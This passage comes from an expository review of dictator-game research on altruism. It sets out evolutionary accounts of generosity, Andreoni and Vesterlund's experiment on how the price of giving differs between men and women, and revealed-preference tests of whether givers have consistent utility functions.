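An agent should cooperate when the probability q of meeting its partner again exceeds c / [(b − c)(T − 1)], where c is the cost of cooperating, b is the benefit and T is the number of rounds. With the numbers above, it should cooperate even if it is 94 percent sure it will never see its partner again. If only half of all partners reciprocate, the threshold doubles to about 11 percent, which is still low. In the simulations, selection also produced agents that cooperated when the clues pointed to a one-shot meeting.

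These models are harder to apply to a dictator in a double-blind experiment. They favour cooperation because the agent is uncertain about meeting the other person again, and Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) argue that the evolved behaviour matches what an unbiased reasoner would do with the same information. An unbiased dictator who has read that she will never meet the recipient should put the chance of meeting again near zero and keep the money. To explain her gift, the theory needs the extra assumption that her evolved generosity does not fully respond to the instructions. That is plausible, since our ancestors did not have written instructions. Koch and Normann's result is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because people who give in case they are repaid should give less to a stranger who does not even know that there is anyone to repay.

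Defenders of "strong reciprocity", the view that people are disposed to cooperate and to punish those who don't, even when this leaves them worse off and they expect no repayment, object to the whole approach. Fehr and Henrich, in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003), argue that our ancestors did have fleeting encounters with strangers, and that treating a stranger like a lifelong neighbour could be dangerous, so selection should have made people good at distinguishing them. Experiments suggest that people can do this, because they cooperate more when they will meet again. On this view, one-shot generosity needs its own explanation, such as competition between groups, in which groups with more cooperators survive better and pass on their norms.

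The evidence about repeated play does not settle this, because both sides expect more cooperation when the relationship lasts. Delton and colleagues' explanation requires people to cooperate too often in one-shot meetings, but not as often as in repeated ones. Explanations based on group competition also have a difficulty, because they require groups to stay different from one another despite migration. Otherwise, selfish individuals inside the cooperative groups will do best of all.

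Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, explain fairness by partner choice. People who take too much of what a joint effort produces lose their partners to better ones, and people who accept too little do worse than they could elsewhere. Over many generations, this competition favours people who share in proportion to what each has contributed. The account predicts that giving in dictator games will depend on who has a claim to the money. If the money is a windfall, neither player has contributed anything and an even split looks fair. If the dictator won it in a quiz, keeping it looks fair, and nearly all the dictators of Cherry and colleagues did so. The chance of meeting the same partner again would not predict that difference. Partner choice explains less well why some dictators keep a windfall, or why people give to charities, since such gifts are hard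 to see as a fair division of joint earnings.

### Painted eyes

If generosity evolved to protect a reputation, even a crude sign of an observer might trigger it. Haley and Fessler (2005) showed some dictators a pair of stylised eyes on the computer screen and found that they were more likely to give. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) tested the idea in a university coffee room with an honesty box. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when a picture of eyes hung above the price list as in weeks when the picture showed flowers.

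Later dictator games weakened the evidence that pictures of eyes increase giving. Nettle and colleagues (2013) combined their own experiment with earlier ones and concluded that eyes made people more likely to give something but did not raise the average gift. Northover and colleagues (2017) then ran larger meta-analyses, covering 26 experiments on the amount given and 27 on whether people gave at all, and found no reliable effect on either. Pictures of eyes may still discourage littering and theft, for which a meta-analysis by Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) found better evidence, but their effect in dictator games is probably absent or very small.

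This is weaker evidence against reputation theories than it seems, because people may care about real observers and ignore pictures. A strong effect wouldn't have helped the selfish model much either. It would have shown that people give more when they feel watched, but the model has trouble explaining why some people give even when they don't feel watched.

### Why a motive evolved and what it is

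The evolutionary accounts can all be true while the purely selfish model is false. Parental love may exist because parents who loved their children left more descendants than parents who did not. But a mother who sits up with a sick child does so because she wants the child to recover, not because she wants more grandchildren.

Baumard and colleagues make the same point about fairness. Someone who behaves well only when it benefits her has to keep checking who might be watching, and a single misjudgement can ruin her reputation. Caring about fairness for its own sake may take less effort and carry less risk than trying to look fair. If that is right, natural selection produced people who give in a double-blind experiment because they are not calculating, and the advantage to their ancestors is not part of their utility.

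A dictator's preferences aren't selfish just because giving benefited her ancestors. The relevant evidence is how she chooses when only she knows what she did, and how her choices change when the same gift costs her more or less.

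## What did Andreoni and Vesterlund find when they changed the price of giving?

Andreoni and Vesterlund gave 142 economics students, 95 men and 47 women, a sheet with eight decisions to see how giving responds to its price. Seventy of the students were at the University of Wisconsin and 72 at Iowa State University. The decisions differed in the number of tokens or in the value of a token held or passed, and each student saw them in a random order. Sessions lasted less than an hour, and students earned an average of $9.60.

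The experimenters carried out only one of each student's decisions, picked at random, so students had to treat every decision as one that might count. They limited the number of decisions to eight because adding more would have made each one less likely to count, and they wanted each to be worth some thought.

The price of giving ranged from 1/3 to 3. Three of the prices appeared twice with different numbers of tokens, which let the experimenters check whether students gave a different share when they had more money.

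| Tokens | Points per token held / passed | Price of giving | Recipient got (all) | Recipient got (from men) | Recipient got (from women) | Men's sacrifice | Women's sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 / 3 | 1/3 | $3.79 | $4.18 | $3.01 | 35% | 25% |
| 60 | 1 / 2 | 1/2 | $4.02 | $4.30 | $3.49 | 36% | 29% |
| 75 | 1 / 2 | 1/2 | $4.68 | $5.00 | $4.03 | 33% | 27% |
| 60 | 1 / 1 | 1 | $1.54 | $1.36 | $1.91 | 23% | 32% |
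| 100 | 1 / 1 | 1 | $2.52 | $2.33 | $2.92 | 23% | 29% |
| 60 | 2 / 1 | 2 | $1.42 | $1.21 | $1.82 | 20% | 30% |
| 75 | 2 / 1 | 2 | $1.71 | $1.42 | $2.29 | 19% | 31% |
| 40 | 3 / 1 | 3 | $0.89 | $0.67 | $1.32 | 17% | 33% |
| Average | | | $2.57 | $2.56 | $2.60 | 26% | 29% |

The dollar amounts come from the paper, and the two sacrifice columns show the share of tokens passed, calculated from those amounts. In the top row, the recipient got $3.79 on average, or 37.9 points. Each passed token was worth 3 points, so the students passed about 12.6 of their 40 tokens, or 32 percent. In the row with 60 tokens at a price of 1, the recipient got $1.54, so the students passed 15.4 tokens, or 26 percent.

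### Money received and money given up

The recipient got about two and a half times as much at a price of one-third as at a price of 1, even though the students had a third fewer tokens to divide. For every dollar a student could have kept, the recipient got 95 cents at the low price and 26 cents at the higher one, a ratio of about 3.7. If the students had passed the same share of their tokens at both prices, the recipient would still have got three times as much per dollar, because each passed token was worth three times as much at the low price. The remaining factor of about 1.2 came from students passing a larger share of their tokens at the low price.

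The purely selfish model predicts no giving at any of the five prices, and it is wrong at all of them. At a price of 1, the students gave 25.6 percent of $6 and 25.2 percent of $10, close to the roughly 25 percent given in earlier dictator games. So making eight decisions on one sheet does not seem to have made them unusually generous.

The size of students' endowments made little difference to the share they gave. For each price tested at two endowments, Andreoni and Vesterlund could not reject the hypothesis that the share was the same at both, for men or for women. The widest gap between endowments was $6 versus $10, so we can't infer much about larger sums.

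### The sexes moved in opposite directions

The overall sacrifice changed so little because men and women changed in opposite ways. When the price fell from 1 (with 60 tokens) to one-third, the share of their tokens that men gave up rose from 23 to 35 percent, while the share that women gave up fell from 32 to 25 percent. Recipients still got more money at the lower price, $4.18 instead of $1.36 with men giving and $3.01 instead of $1.91 with women giving.

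Economists measure this kind of response with the price elasticity of demand, which here is the percentage change in the recipient's payoff divided by the percentage change in the price of giving. It is normally negative, since people buy less of something as its price rises. The money a dictator gives up equals the price times the recipient's payoff, so if the price halves and the payoff doubles, she gives up the same amount as before and the elasticity is −1. If the payoff more than doubles, she gives up more, the elasticity is below −1, and demand is elastic. If the payoff rises but less than doubles, she gives up less, and demand is inelastic.

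For price changes as large as these, it matters whether one takes the percentage from the starting point or the end point. Andreoni and Vesterlund used an arc elasticity, which usually avoids the choice by measuring both changes from the midpoint. They worked it out for each student at two places where the endowment stayed the same while the price changed, and then averaged over the students:

| Price change | Value of tokens if held | Men, average of individuals | Women, average of individuals | Men, from group averages | Women, from group averages |
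|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 1 | $6 | −1.12 | −0.70 | −1.56 | −0.88 |
| 2 to 3 | $12 | −1.03 | −0.60 | −1.44 | −0.80 |

The last two columns apply the midpoint formula to the average payoffs in the table of eight decisions. Between prices of one-half and 1, for instance, the recipient's payoff from men fell from $4.30 to $1.36, or 104 percent of the midpoint, while the price rose by 67 percent of its midpoint, so the elasticity is −1.56. These elasticities are larger in magnitude than the published ones, presumably because a student who passes nothing at either price has an elasticity of zero and pulls the average of individuals towards zero. Under both methods, men's elasticity is more negative than −1 and women's is less negative, which is why men's sacrifice rose as giving got cheaper and women's fell.

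Men's response was also uneven. They sacrificed 17 to 20 percent at prices of 2 and 3, 23 percent at a price of 1, and 33 to 36 percent at prices of one-half and one-third. About two-thirds of the total rise came between prices of 1 and one-half.

### Three kinds of giver

A single elasticity hides how differently individual students behaved. Andreoni and Vesterlund found three patterns, each of which matches a simple utility function.

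A selfish student passes nothing at any price, just as the purely selfish model predicts.

An equaliser chooses equal payoffs at every price. Her utility is the smaller of the two payoffs (economists call this Leontief utility), so an extra dollar for the richer person doesn't increase it.

A total-maximiser gives every token to whoever gains most from it. This person's utility is the sum of the two payoffs, so the two people's dollars are perfect substitutes. All the students who fitted this pattern exactly were men.

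| Type | 40 tokens, worth 1 held and 3 passed | 40 tokens, worth 3 held and 1 passed | Men nearest this type (exact fits) | Women nearest this type (exact fits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Passes 0: $4 for self, $0 for other | Passes 0: $12 and $0 | 45 (24) | 17 (7) |
| Equaliser | Passes 10: $3 and $3 | Passes 30: $3 and $3 | 24 (13) | 25 (10) |
| Total-maximiser | Passes 40: $0 and $12 | Passes 0: $12 and $0 | 26 (8) | 4 (0) |

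About 47 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women fitted one of the types exactly in all eight decisions. The researchers assigned each of the other students to the type whose choices were closest to the student's own. One woman was exactly halfway between the equalisers and the total-maximisers, and is counted here as half of each. Overall, 54 percent of the women and 25 percent of the men were closest to the equalisers, while about 10 percent of the women and 27 percent of the men were closest to the total-maximisers.

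An equaliser passes fewer tokens as the price of giving falls, because she needs fewer to make the stranger's payoff equal to her own. A total-maximiser passes more, switching from keeping everything when the price is above 1 to passing everything when it is below 1.

At a price of exactly 1, the total is the same however a total-maximiser divides the tokens, so every split is equally good to him. Andreoni and Miller's sample, which included all of these students, had 11 exact total-maximisers. At a price of 1, six of them kept everything, three split evenly, one gave everything away, and one split $6 evenly but kept the whole $10. This is why men's giving varied most at a price of 1, the price that most dictator games use.

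Could the mix of types alone produce the difference between the sexes? Suppose that every student behaved exactly like the nearest type, and that total-maximisers passed a quarter of their tokens at a price of 1, roughly what those 11 people did on average. The sacrifices would then be:

| Price of giving | Men, actual | Men, from the types | Women, actual | Women, from the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
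| 1/3 | 35% | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| 1/2 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% | 31% | 29% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 17% | 19% | 33% | 41% |

The predictions for men are all within four points of the actual figures, including the jump between a price of 1 and a price of one-half. The predictions for women are close at low prices but too high at high ones, because many of the women nearest to the equalisers stopped short of equality. At a price of 3, equality requires giving up three-quarters of one's money, and most of them gave much less. The good fit is unsurprising, since the types come from the same choices being predicted. But it does show that a different mix of types among men and women is enough to produce the opposite movements.

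Summaries of the study tend to simplify these results. Croson and Gneezy (2009), in *Gender Differences in Preferences*, describe women as more concerned with equalising earnings and men as more concerned with maximising total earnings (efficiency). This is a fair comparison between the sexes, but it is a misleading description of men, since far more of them were closest to selfish (45) than to total-maximising (26). Eight of the 95 men maximised the total in every decision.

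The claim that men are more often perfectly selfish is the weakest part of the classification. Twenty-four of the 95 men (25 percent) and seven of the 47 women (15 percent) passed nothing, and with groups of this size, a gap that big or bigger would turn up by chance about one time in six. The evidence that men and women differ in their overall mix of the three types is much stronger. If the proportions were really the same, a difference as large as the one in the table would arise about once in 800 experiments. That difference comes almost entirely from the equalisers and total-maximisers.

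### Demand curves that cross

A demand curve for giving shows how much money people provide to a stranger at each price. The men's and women's curves cross, with men giving less than women at high prices and more at low ones. For students who fitted a type exactly, Andreoni and Vesterlund derived demand from that type's utility function. For the others, they estimated a separate equation for each sex. They then combined these results for each sex, weighting each by the number of students it described.

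For a student with $10 (100 points) who fitted no type exactly, the estimated equations come to roughly

recipient's points = 44.2/p − 18.5 for men, and

recipient's points = 28.9/p − 2.5 for women,

where p is the price of giving. At a price of one-third, this is 114 points from men and 84 from women. At a price of 1 it is 26 from each. At a price of 3, women still give about 7 points, and the men's equation goes below zero, which in practice means that a typical man of this kind gives nothing. The two equations give the same answer at a price of about 0.96. In the raw averages, which include the exact types, men are clearly ahead at one-half and clearly behind at 1. No budget had a price in between, so the experiment cannot place the crossing any more precisely than that.

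Averaging over the eight decisions hides these differences. The recipient got an average of $2.56 from men and $2.60 from women, a 4-cent difference that is far from statistically significant. Men gave more in the three decisions with low prices, by $1.17, $0.81 and $0.97, a total of $2.95. Women gave more in the other five, by a total of $3.27. These leads almost cancel only because of the particular prices included. Without the decision at a price of 3, men would have come out 5 cents ahead. Men and women differed more in what they sacrificed, with women giving up 29 percent of their tokens on average and men 26 percent.

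The men's individual averages also varied more, with a standard deviation of $1.18 compared with $0.83 for women, which is consistent with more men being at the extremes.

The crossing may explain why some earlier experiments found women more generous and others found no difference. Most of them used a price of 1, which is close to the crossing and is where men's giving varies most, so small samples could easily disagree. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the experiments also differed in anonymity and in whether men and women took part in separate groups.

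Andreoni and Vesterlund also looked for the pattern outside the laboratory, in work by Andreoni, Brown and Rischall that used surveys from 1992 and 1994 to study how donations to charity respond to the tax deduction. Among single people, men's donations were more price-elastic than women's, and the two demand curves crossed much as they had in the experiment. The same held when married couples in which the husband mainly decided on donations were compared with those in which the wife did. If that is right, a tax deduction directs more of its subsidy to the charities that men prefer.

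The other example is restaurant tips. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Lynn interviewed customers as they left more than 40 restaurants in Houston, and 2,141 of them gave usable answers. The typical man tipped a larger percentage than the typical woman on bills up to about $27, and a smaller percentage on larger bills. Andreoni and Vesterlund call this perfectly consistent with their own result, because meeting the 15 percent norm costs more when the bill is larger. But a larger bill does not change the price of giving, since a dollar of tip still costs the customer a dollar. It raises only the total cost of meeting the norm, so the tipping data are at best an analogy.

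### How far to trust the result

The researchers designed the experiment to test whether one stable set of preferences could explain each person's choices, and they split the data by sex later. This had the advantage that the students had no hint that sex mattered, but two-thirds of them were men, so every comparison includes only 47 women. Statistically, the sample is about as informative as one with 63 men and 63 women.

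The low-price results are weaker than the abstract makes them sound. In the three decisions where giving was cheap, the p-values (the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if men and women were really the same) were 0.026, 0.07 and 0.063. All three are one-tailed, which means that they count only gaps in which men give more. That is legitimate if the researchers had predicted the direction beforehand, and here the earlier evidence pointed both ways. Rigdon and Levine (2009), in *The Role of Expectations and Gender in Altruism*, recalculated the tests to allow for a gap in either direction:

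| Price of giving | Tokens | Who gave more | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 40 | Men | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 1/2 | 60 | Men | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1/2 | 75 | Men | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 60 | Women | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 100 | Women | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| 2 | 60 | Women | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 75 | Women | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 40 | Women | 0.002 | 0.004 |

In two-tailed tests at the 5 percent level, all three gaps at prices above 1 are significant, and none of the three low-price gaps is. The eight rows are not independent evidence, because the same 142 people made all eight decisions. A few unusually generous men would affect all three low-price rows.

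The elasticities provide a better test of the main claim because they compare each student with herself at two prices. The difference in elasticity between men and women has a p-value of 0.007 between prices of one-half and 1, and 0.089 between prices of 2 and 3. These p-values also appear to be one-tailed, and doubling them gives about 0.014 and 0.18. So there is decent evidence that men reacted more strongly than women as the price changed around 1, but little evidence about what happens between 2 and 3. A difference in elasticity alone doesn't show that the curves cross, because women could be less sensitive to price and still give more at every price. The claim that men are more generous when giving is cheap depends on the three low-price rows, and it is the study's least well-supported finding.

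The size of the gaps is also uncertain. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, collected the raw data from 53 papers in which the price of giving was 1. When the recipient was an anonymous person, women gave 2.3 percentage points more than men. The typical study had 130 subjects, which gives it only a 9 percent chance of detecting a gap that small. Detecting it reliably would take more than 3,000. Among Andreoni and Vesterlund's 142 students, the gap was 9 points with 60 tokens and 6 points with 100. When a real difference is modest, small studies that detect it tend to exaggerate its size, because only exaggerated estimates reach significance.

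*Gender differences in dictator giving* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. All 1,161 subjects both gave and received, as in the 2001 experiment. After adjustment for age, personality, reasoning ability and other factors, women gave 7.5 points more than men, midway between the two gaps from 2001. A separate and serious objection to this study is that giving and receiving in the same session may change how people respond to the price. Bilén and colleagues also warn against applying their result to other prices.

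Later work on the types is more reassuring. *Gender differences in the trade-off between objective equality and efficiency* analysed 6,955 decisions in which a person chose between equal payoffs for three people and a division with a higher total. In most versions the decider's own payoff was the same either way, for example 13 cents each against 13, 23 and 13 cents. Women chose equality more often than men. The design has no price of giving in the usual sense, so it cannot confirm that men's and women's demand curves cross. But it uses a far larger sample and a different task, and it supports the idea that more women than men are equalisers. A working paper by Baltrusch likewise found that women lean towards giving half and men towards giving everything or nothing.

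The sheet itself could also have prompted the response. A student who sees eight lines that differ only in their numbers may conclude that the numbers are supposed to matter. That could inflate the response to price, but it is hard to see why it would push men's sacrifice up and women's down. Paying attention to the numbers also wouldn't lead every student to the same answer, since a person who wants equality and a person who wants the largest total would respond to them in opposite ways.

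The 2001 paper and *Giving According to GARP* share most of their subjects. Andreoni and Miller had 176 subjects in five sessions, and the first four sessions are the 142 students from the 2001 paper, with the same eight decisions and the same average earnings of $9.60. Both papers report that students fall into selfish, equalising and total-maximising types and that giving rises as its price falls, but this agreement comes mostly from counting the same people twice.

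The only new observations in the second paper come from 34 students in the fifth session, who made the original eight decisions plus three more. They passed 37 percent of 40 tokens at a price of one-quarter, 17 percent of 80 tokens at a price of 1, and 8.5 percent of 40 tokens at a price of 4. Students again passed a larger share when the price was lower, this time over a wider range of prices. The paper does not divide these students by sex, so the results add a little evidence that people respond to the price but none that men and women respond differently.

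## Can one stable set of preferences explain each person's choices?

Fewer than half of Andreoni and Vesterlund's students fitted one of the three types exactly. The rest may have had preferences that no simple formula describes, or they may have had no settled preferences about giving and filled in the form more or less randomly. To tell these possibilities apart, Andreoni and Miller tried searching the choices of those 142 students and the 34 from the later session for contradictions, which doesn't require guessing what anyone's utility function looks like.

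### What a choice reveals

A person who picks outcome A when she could have had outcome B presumably likes A at least as much as B. Economists say that she has directly revealed a preference for A over B. If B would have left her with tokens to spare, the preference is strict, because she could have had everything in B and a little more but still chose A. If she then picks B from another budget when she could have had C, she has indirectly revealed a preference for A over C.

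Two decisions on the students' form show how a contradiction can arise. In both, the student has 40 tokens. Suppose she passes 5 tokens when giving is cheap and 35 when it is expensive:

| | Token worth 1 held, 3 passed | Token worth 3 held, 1 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens she passes | 5 | 35 |
| Outcome she picks | $3.50 for self, $1.50 for stranger | $1.50 for self, $3.50 for stranger |
| Tokens she could have passed instead | 12 | 28 |
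| Outcome she turns down | $2.80 for self, $3.60 for stranger | $3.60 for self, $2.80 for stranger |

The outcome she turns down in the cheap decision is better for both people than the one she picks in the expensive decision. If she doesn't mind either person getting more money, her cheap decision shows that she prefers $3.50 and $1.50 to $1.50 and $3.50. By the same reasoning, her expensive decision shows the reverse. No single ranking of outcomes could produce both choices.

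Someone who equalises payoffs passes more tokens when giving is expensive, so doing this is not in itself a contradiction. On these two budgets, a person's choices clearly contradict each other only if the person passes fewer than 10 tokens at the low price and more than 30 at the high price.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids such contradictions over any number of choices. If a person's choices reveal a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, she must never choose B when A would have left her with money to spare. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of the theory, describes GARP as a ban on cycles, which are chains of revealed preferences that lead from an outcome back to itself. A cycle violates GARP if at least one of its preferences is strict.

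In a theorem that Hal Varian later restated, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices satisfy GARP, they maximise some utility function that rises with both payoffs and has no sudden jumps. If the choices violate GARP, no such function exists. A researcher can therefore check GARP instead of trying such functions one by one.

### How serious a violation is, and how likely

A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a slip of one token from complete confusion, so Andreoni and Miller also measured how bad each violation was, using Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. Shrinking a person's budgets removes some of her revealed preferences, because she could no longer have afforded some of the outcomes she turned down. The index is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which her choices no longer contradict each other. The student in the table could have had the outcome she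 picked in the other decision for about 26.7 of her 40 tokens, so her index is 0.67.

Now suppose she had passed 10 tokens in the cheap decision and 35 in the expensive one. This also violates GARP, but barely, because her first choice, $3 each, lies exactly on the edge of the second budget. Shrinking that budget by any amount removes the contradiction, so her index is 1. Such violations don't mean much because, as the survey notes, people who can choose only whole units may violate GARP even if their preferences are stable.

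A low number of violations is impressive only if people without stable preferences would have had many. On the two budgets in the table, someone who picked a point on each line at random would clearly contradict herself only about one time in 16, so two decisions reveal little. Andreoni and Miller used a test that Stephen Bronars had proposed in 1987. They simulated 50,000 people who chose at random on every budget and counted how many violated the axioms. They then repeated the simulation with people whose choice on each budget came from a randomly drawn real subject. This checked whether the budgets could expose contradictions among the choices subjects actually made. If nearly all the subjects had picked the ends of the lines, contradictions would have been rare even if random points often produced them.

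| | Eight budgets | Eleven budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Real subjects | 142 | 34 |
| Real subjects with any violation | 13 (9%) | 5 (15%) |
| Simulated people choosing at random, with a violation | 78.1% | 94.7% |
| Simulated people mixing real subjects' choices, with a violation | 76.4% | 85.7% |

Of the 18 people with violations, 14 had an index of 1, and the other four had indices of 0.98, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.83. The index has no natural cutoff, but Varian had suggested 0.95. Three people, or 1.7 percent of the 176, fell below that. The choices of the person at 0.83 contradicted each other in several ways that no small adjustment could reconcile.

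The "three in 176" figure slightly overstates the evidence for consistency. The 40 people who kept everything, and everyone else who fitted one of the three types exactly, could not have violated GARP, because a utility function fits their choices by definition. All 18 violators therefore came from the other 100 subjects, though 18 percent is still far below the rate for random choosers. The 0.95 cutoff is also easy to reach with so few decisions. In a later simulation on eight randomly drawn budgets, random choosers had an average index of 0.91. The small number of people with any violation is better evidence of consistency than the small number below the cutoff.

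### Utility functions for the people in between

Of the 176 subjects, 40 (22.7 percent) were exactly selfish, 25 (14.2 percent) were exact equalisers and 11 (6.2 percent) were exact total-maximisers. Andreoni and Miller sorted the remaining 100 by the type their choices came closest to and estimated one utility function for each group. They used the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

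U = [a·S^ρ + (1 − a)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here S is the dictator's own payoff and R is the recipient's. The parameter a is the weight the dictator puts on her own payoff, and at a = 1 she is purely selfish. When both people have the same amount, an extra dollar for the recipient is worth as much to the dictator as (1 − a)/a extra dollars for herself.

The parameter ρ describes how willing she is to accept unequal payoffs in exchange for a larger total. At ρ = 1 the two payoffs are perfect substitutes, and with equal weights she maximises their total. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, she becomes an equaliser. At ρ = 0 she gives up the same share of her money at every price. When giving gets cheaper, she gives up a larger share if ρ is above zero and a smaller share if it is below zero. Economists often restate ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(ρ − 1). This is roughly the percentage change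 in the ratio of the stranger's payoff to her own when the price of giving rises by 1 percent.

Maximising this function gives a formula for the share of her money that she keeps, A/(A + p^r), where p is the price of giving, A = (a/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − ρ)) and r = −ρ/(1 − ρ). Putting the published estimates into the formula gives the sacrifices in the last three columns:

| Group | People | a | ρ | σ | Sacrifice at p = 1/3 | At p = 1 | At p = 3 |
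|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 43 | 0.758 | 0.621 | −2.64 | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| Near-equalisers | 28.5 | 0.654 | −0.350 | −0.74 | 32% | 38% | 45% |
| Near-total-maximisers | 28.5 | 0.576 | 0.669 | −3.02 | 78% | 28% | 4% |

(The halves come from the one person who was equally close to two types.)

When both people have the same amount, the nearly selfish group values another dollar for the stranger at about 32 cents of its own money, the near-equalisers at 53 cents and the near-total-maximisers at 74 cents. The nearly selfish differ from the others in more than their level of generosity. They behave almost like selfish people when giving is expensive but give up nearly a quarter of their money when it is cheap. An experiment that tested only a price of 1 would have missed most of their giving.

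The near-equalisers respond to price in the same direction as exact equalisers, but their giving varies less than the 25 to 75 percent range needed to equalise payoffs.

These functions describe groups, and each group's curve is a poor guide to any one member's decision, because individual choices varied around it with a standard deviation of 18 to 24 percentage points of the budget. Most subjects made eight decisions, so Andreoni and Miller could have estimated a function for each person, but they chose to pool the data.

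### Paying to make everyone poorer

GARP and the CES function both assume that more money for either person is never bad. To test this, Andreoni and Miller gave the 34 students in the last session five more decisions. Each decision fixed how 100, 130 or 140 tokens were divided, and the student chose what each token would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If she held 10 tokens and the stranger 130, choosing 10 cents paid her $1 and the stranger $13, while choosing 6 cents paid her 60 cents and the stranger $7.80. Choosing less than 10 cents always cost both people money. Economists would describe these options as an upward-sloping budget line, because both payoffs rise or fall together.

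Eight students (23 percent) chose a value below 10 cents at least once. Of the 21 reduced values, 15 came from the two decisions in which the stranger held far more tokens, where students cut the value to about 5 or 6 cents on average. Only one student ever cut a value to zero. Few students minded being ahead themselves, and the five cuts they made in those decisions were mostly small.

A strict equaliser would never do this, because cutting the value lowers the smaller payoff too. Some of these students seem to have been jealous, which none of the three types allows for. Four of the eight made choices that fit a stable preference for less inequality. The other four did not, and at least one of them had passed the test on all eleven ordinary budgets. The conclusion that nearly everyone has well-behaved preferences therefore depends partly on which choices the experimenters offered. The 23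 percent figure is rough because there were only 34 students, but it is high for behaviour that a well-behaved utility function rules out.

### Fifty decisions from each person

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected enough data to study each person separately. They showed 76 Berkeley undergraduates a graph with the student's own payoff on one axis and a stranger's on the other. In each of 50 rounds, a computer drew a budget at random and the student clicked on a point. The computer then carried out one of each student's decisions, and each student also received money from someone else's decision.

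With 50 budgets that cross often, random choosers have almost no chance of looking consistent. All 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP, with an average index of 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. Of the 76 real students, 54 (71 percent) scored above 0.90 and 41 (54 percent) scored above 0.95.

Only eight students were perfectly consistent, however, and all eight kept everything every time. Another twelve were also selfish throughout, apart from what were presumably mouse slips of a token or two. Of the other 56 students, about 34 scored above 0.90. This is strong evidence that most givers have nearly stable preferences, but the fit is loose for roughly two in five of them. Andreoni and Miller's subjects had near-perfect scores partly because they made so few decisions.

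Fisman and colleagues estimated a separate CES function for each of 45 students, leaving out those who were nearly always selfish or had an index below 0.80. Of these, 24 had a positive ρ and so leaned towards a larger total, 16 had a negative ρ and leaned towards equality, and five were close to zero. This seems to conflict with Andreoni and Miller, who had more equalisers than total-maximisers. But their nearly selfish group also had a positive ρ. With that group counted, about 61 percent of everyone in their sample who was not exactly selfish leaned towards the larger total. The comparable figure for Fisman and colleagues is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, once the five students near zero are set aside. (The working paper swaps the numbers of equalisers and total-maximisers when it describes Andreoni and Miller's results.)

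Only two students maximised the total throughout, and two equalised payoffs almost exactly, compared with 11 and 25 in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. The difference may come from the task. It is easy to work out an equal split of 40 or 60 tokens on a printed form with a calculator, but harder to hit one 50 times with a mouse on budgets with awkward numbers. If so, some of the exact types in the earlier experiment were people with less extreme preferences who picked a convenient round number.

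The 2007 article by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, which has the same title, adds an experiment in which the dictator divides money among herself and two strangers. The experiment separately measures how she trades off her own money against other people's and how she trades off one stranger's money against another's. A two-person game can measure only the first.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, used a similar design with 302 supermarket customers in southern China, about four times as many people as Fisman and colleagues had. Each customer made 22 decisions, picking one of eleven points on each budget line. The researchers then shuffled each person's choices among the budgets thousands of times and compared the resulting consistency indices with the real one. By this test, 79 percent were approximate utility maximisers when dividing money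 with a stranger. This test is stricter than comparing people with random choosers, because shuffling keeps a person's general level of generosity and removes only its connection to the prices. The result also shows that consistent giving isn't limited to American economics students.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether consistency is a general trait. The same 302 people made risky investment choices and divided a food budget between ham and tomatoes. People who were more consistent about giving tended to be more consistent about risk (a rank correlation of 0.41) and, to a lesser degree, about food (0.25). In a separate group of 1,055 customers, consistency on the risk task was not detectably related to consistency in their supermarket purchases over two years. A high consistency score may therefore reflect how someone handles budget problems on a screen as much as how settled their preferences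 are.

### Can any behaviour pass?

Andreoni and Miller conclude that "altruism is rational". An old objection is that this kind of rationality is too easy to achieve. Sen pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that if preferring x to y just means choosing x over y, then a person maximises her utility whatever she does, whether she is a single-minded egoist or "a raving altruist". He called this "a remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences that are inferred from that same behaviour.

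Sen thought the theory could in principle be refuted by someone whose choices contradicted each other, but he doubted that anyone could test this properly on everyday behaviour. People like variety, so having fish on Monday and beef on Tuesday isn't inconsistent, and over longer periods nobody can distinguish an inconsistency from a change of taste. By 1977 there had been very few systematic attempts to test it.

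The dictator experiments avoid most of these problems. Each subject makes all the decisions in one session, which leaves little time for tastes to change. Only one decision counts, so subjects have little reason to choose differently just for variety. Andreoni and Miller mention an experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which subjects divided a budget among eight goods, including Coca-Cola and video games, and 95 percent violated GARP. Aurelio Mattei found violations among 30 to 50 percent of subjects in a similar study. Because real people, and not just simulated ones, fail the test, it is informative that nearly all the dictators passed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a choice between two payoffs is much simpler than a choice among eight goods.

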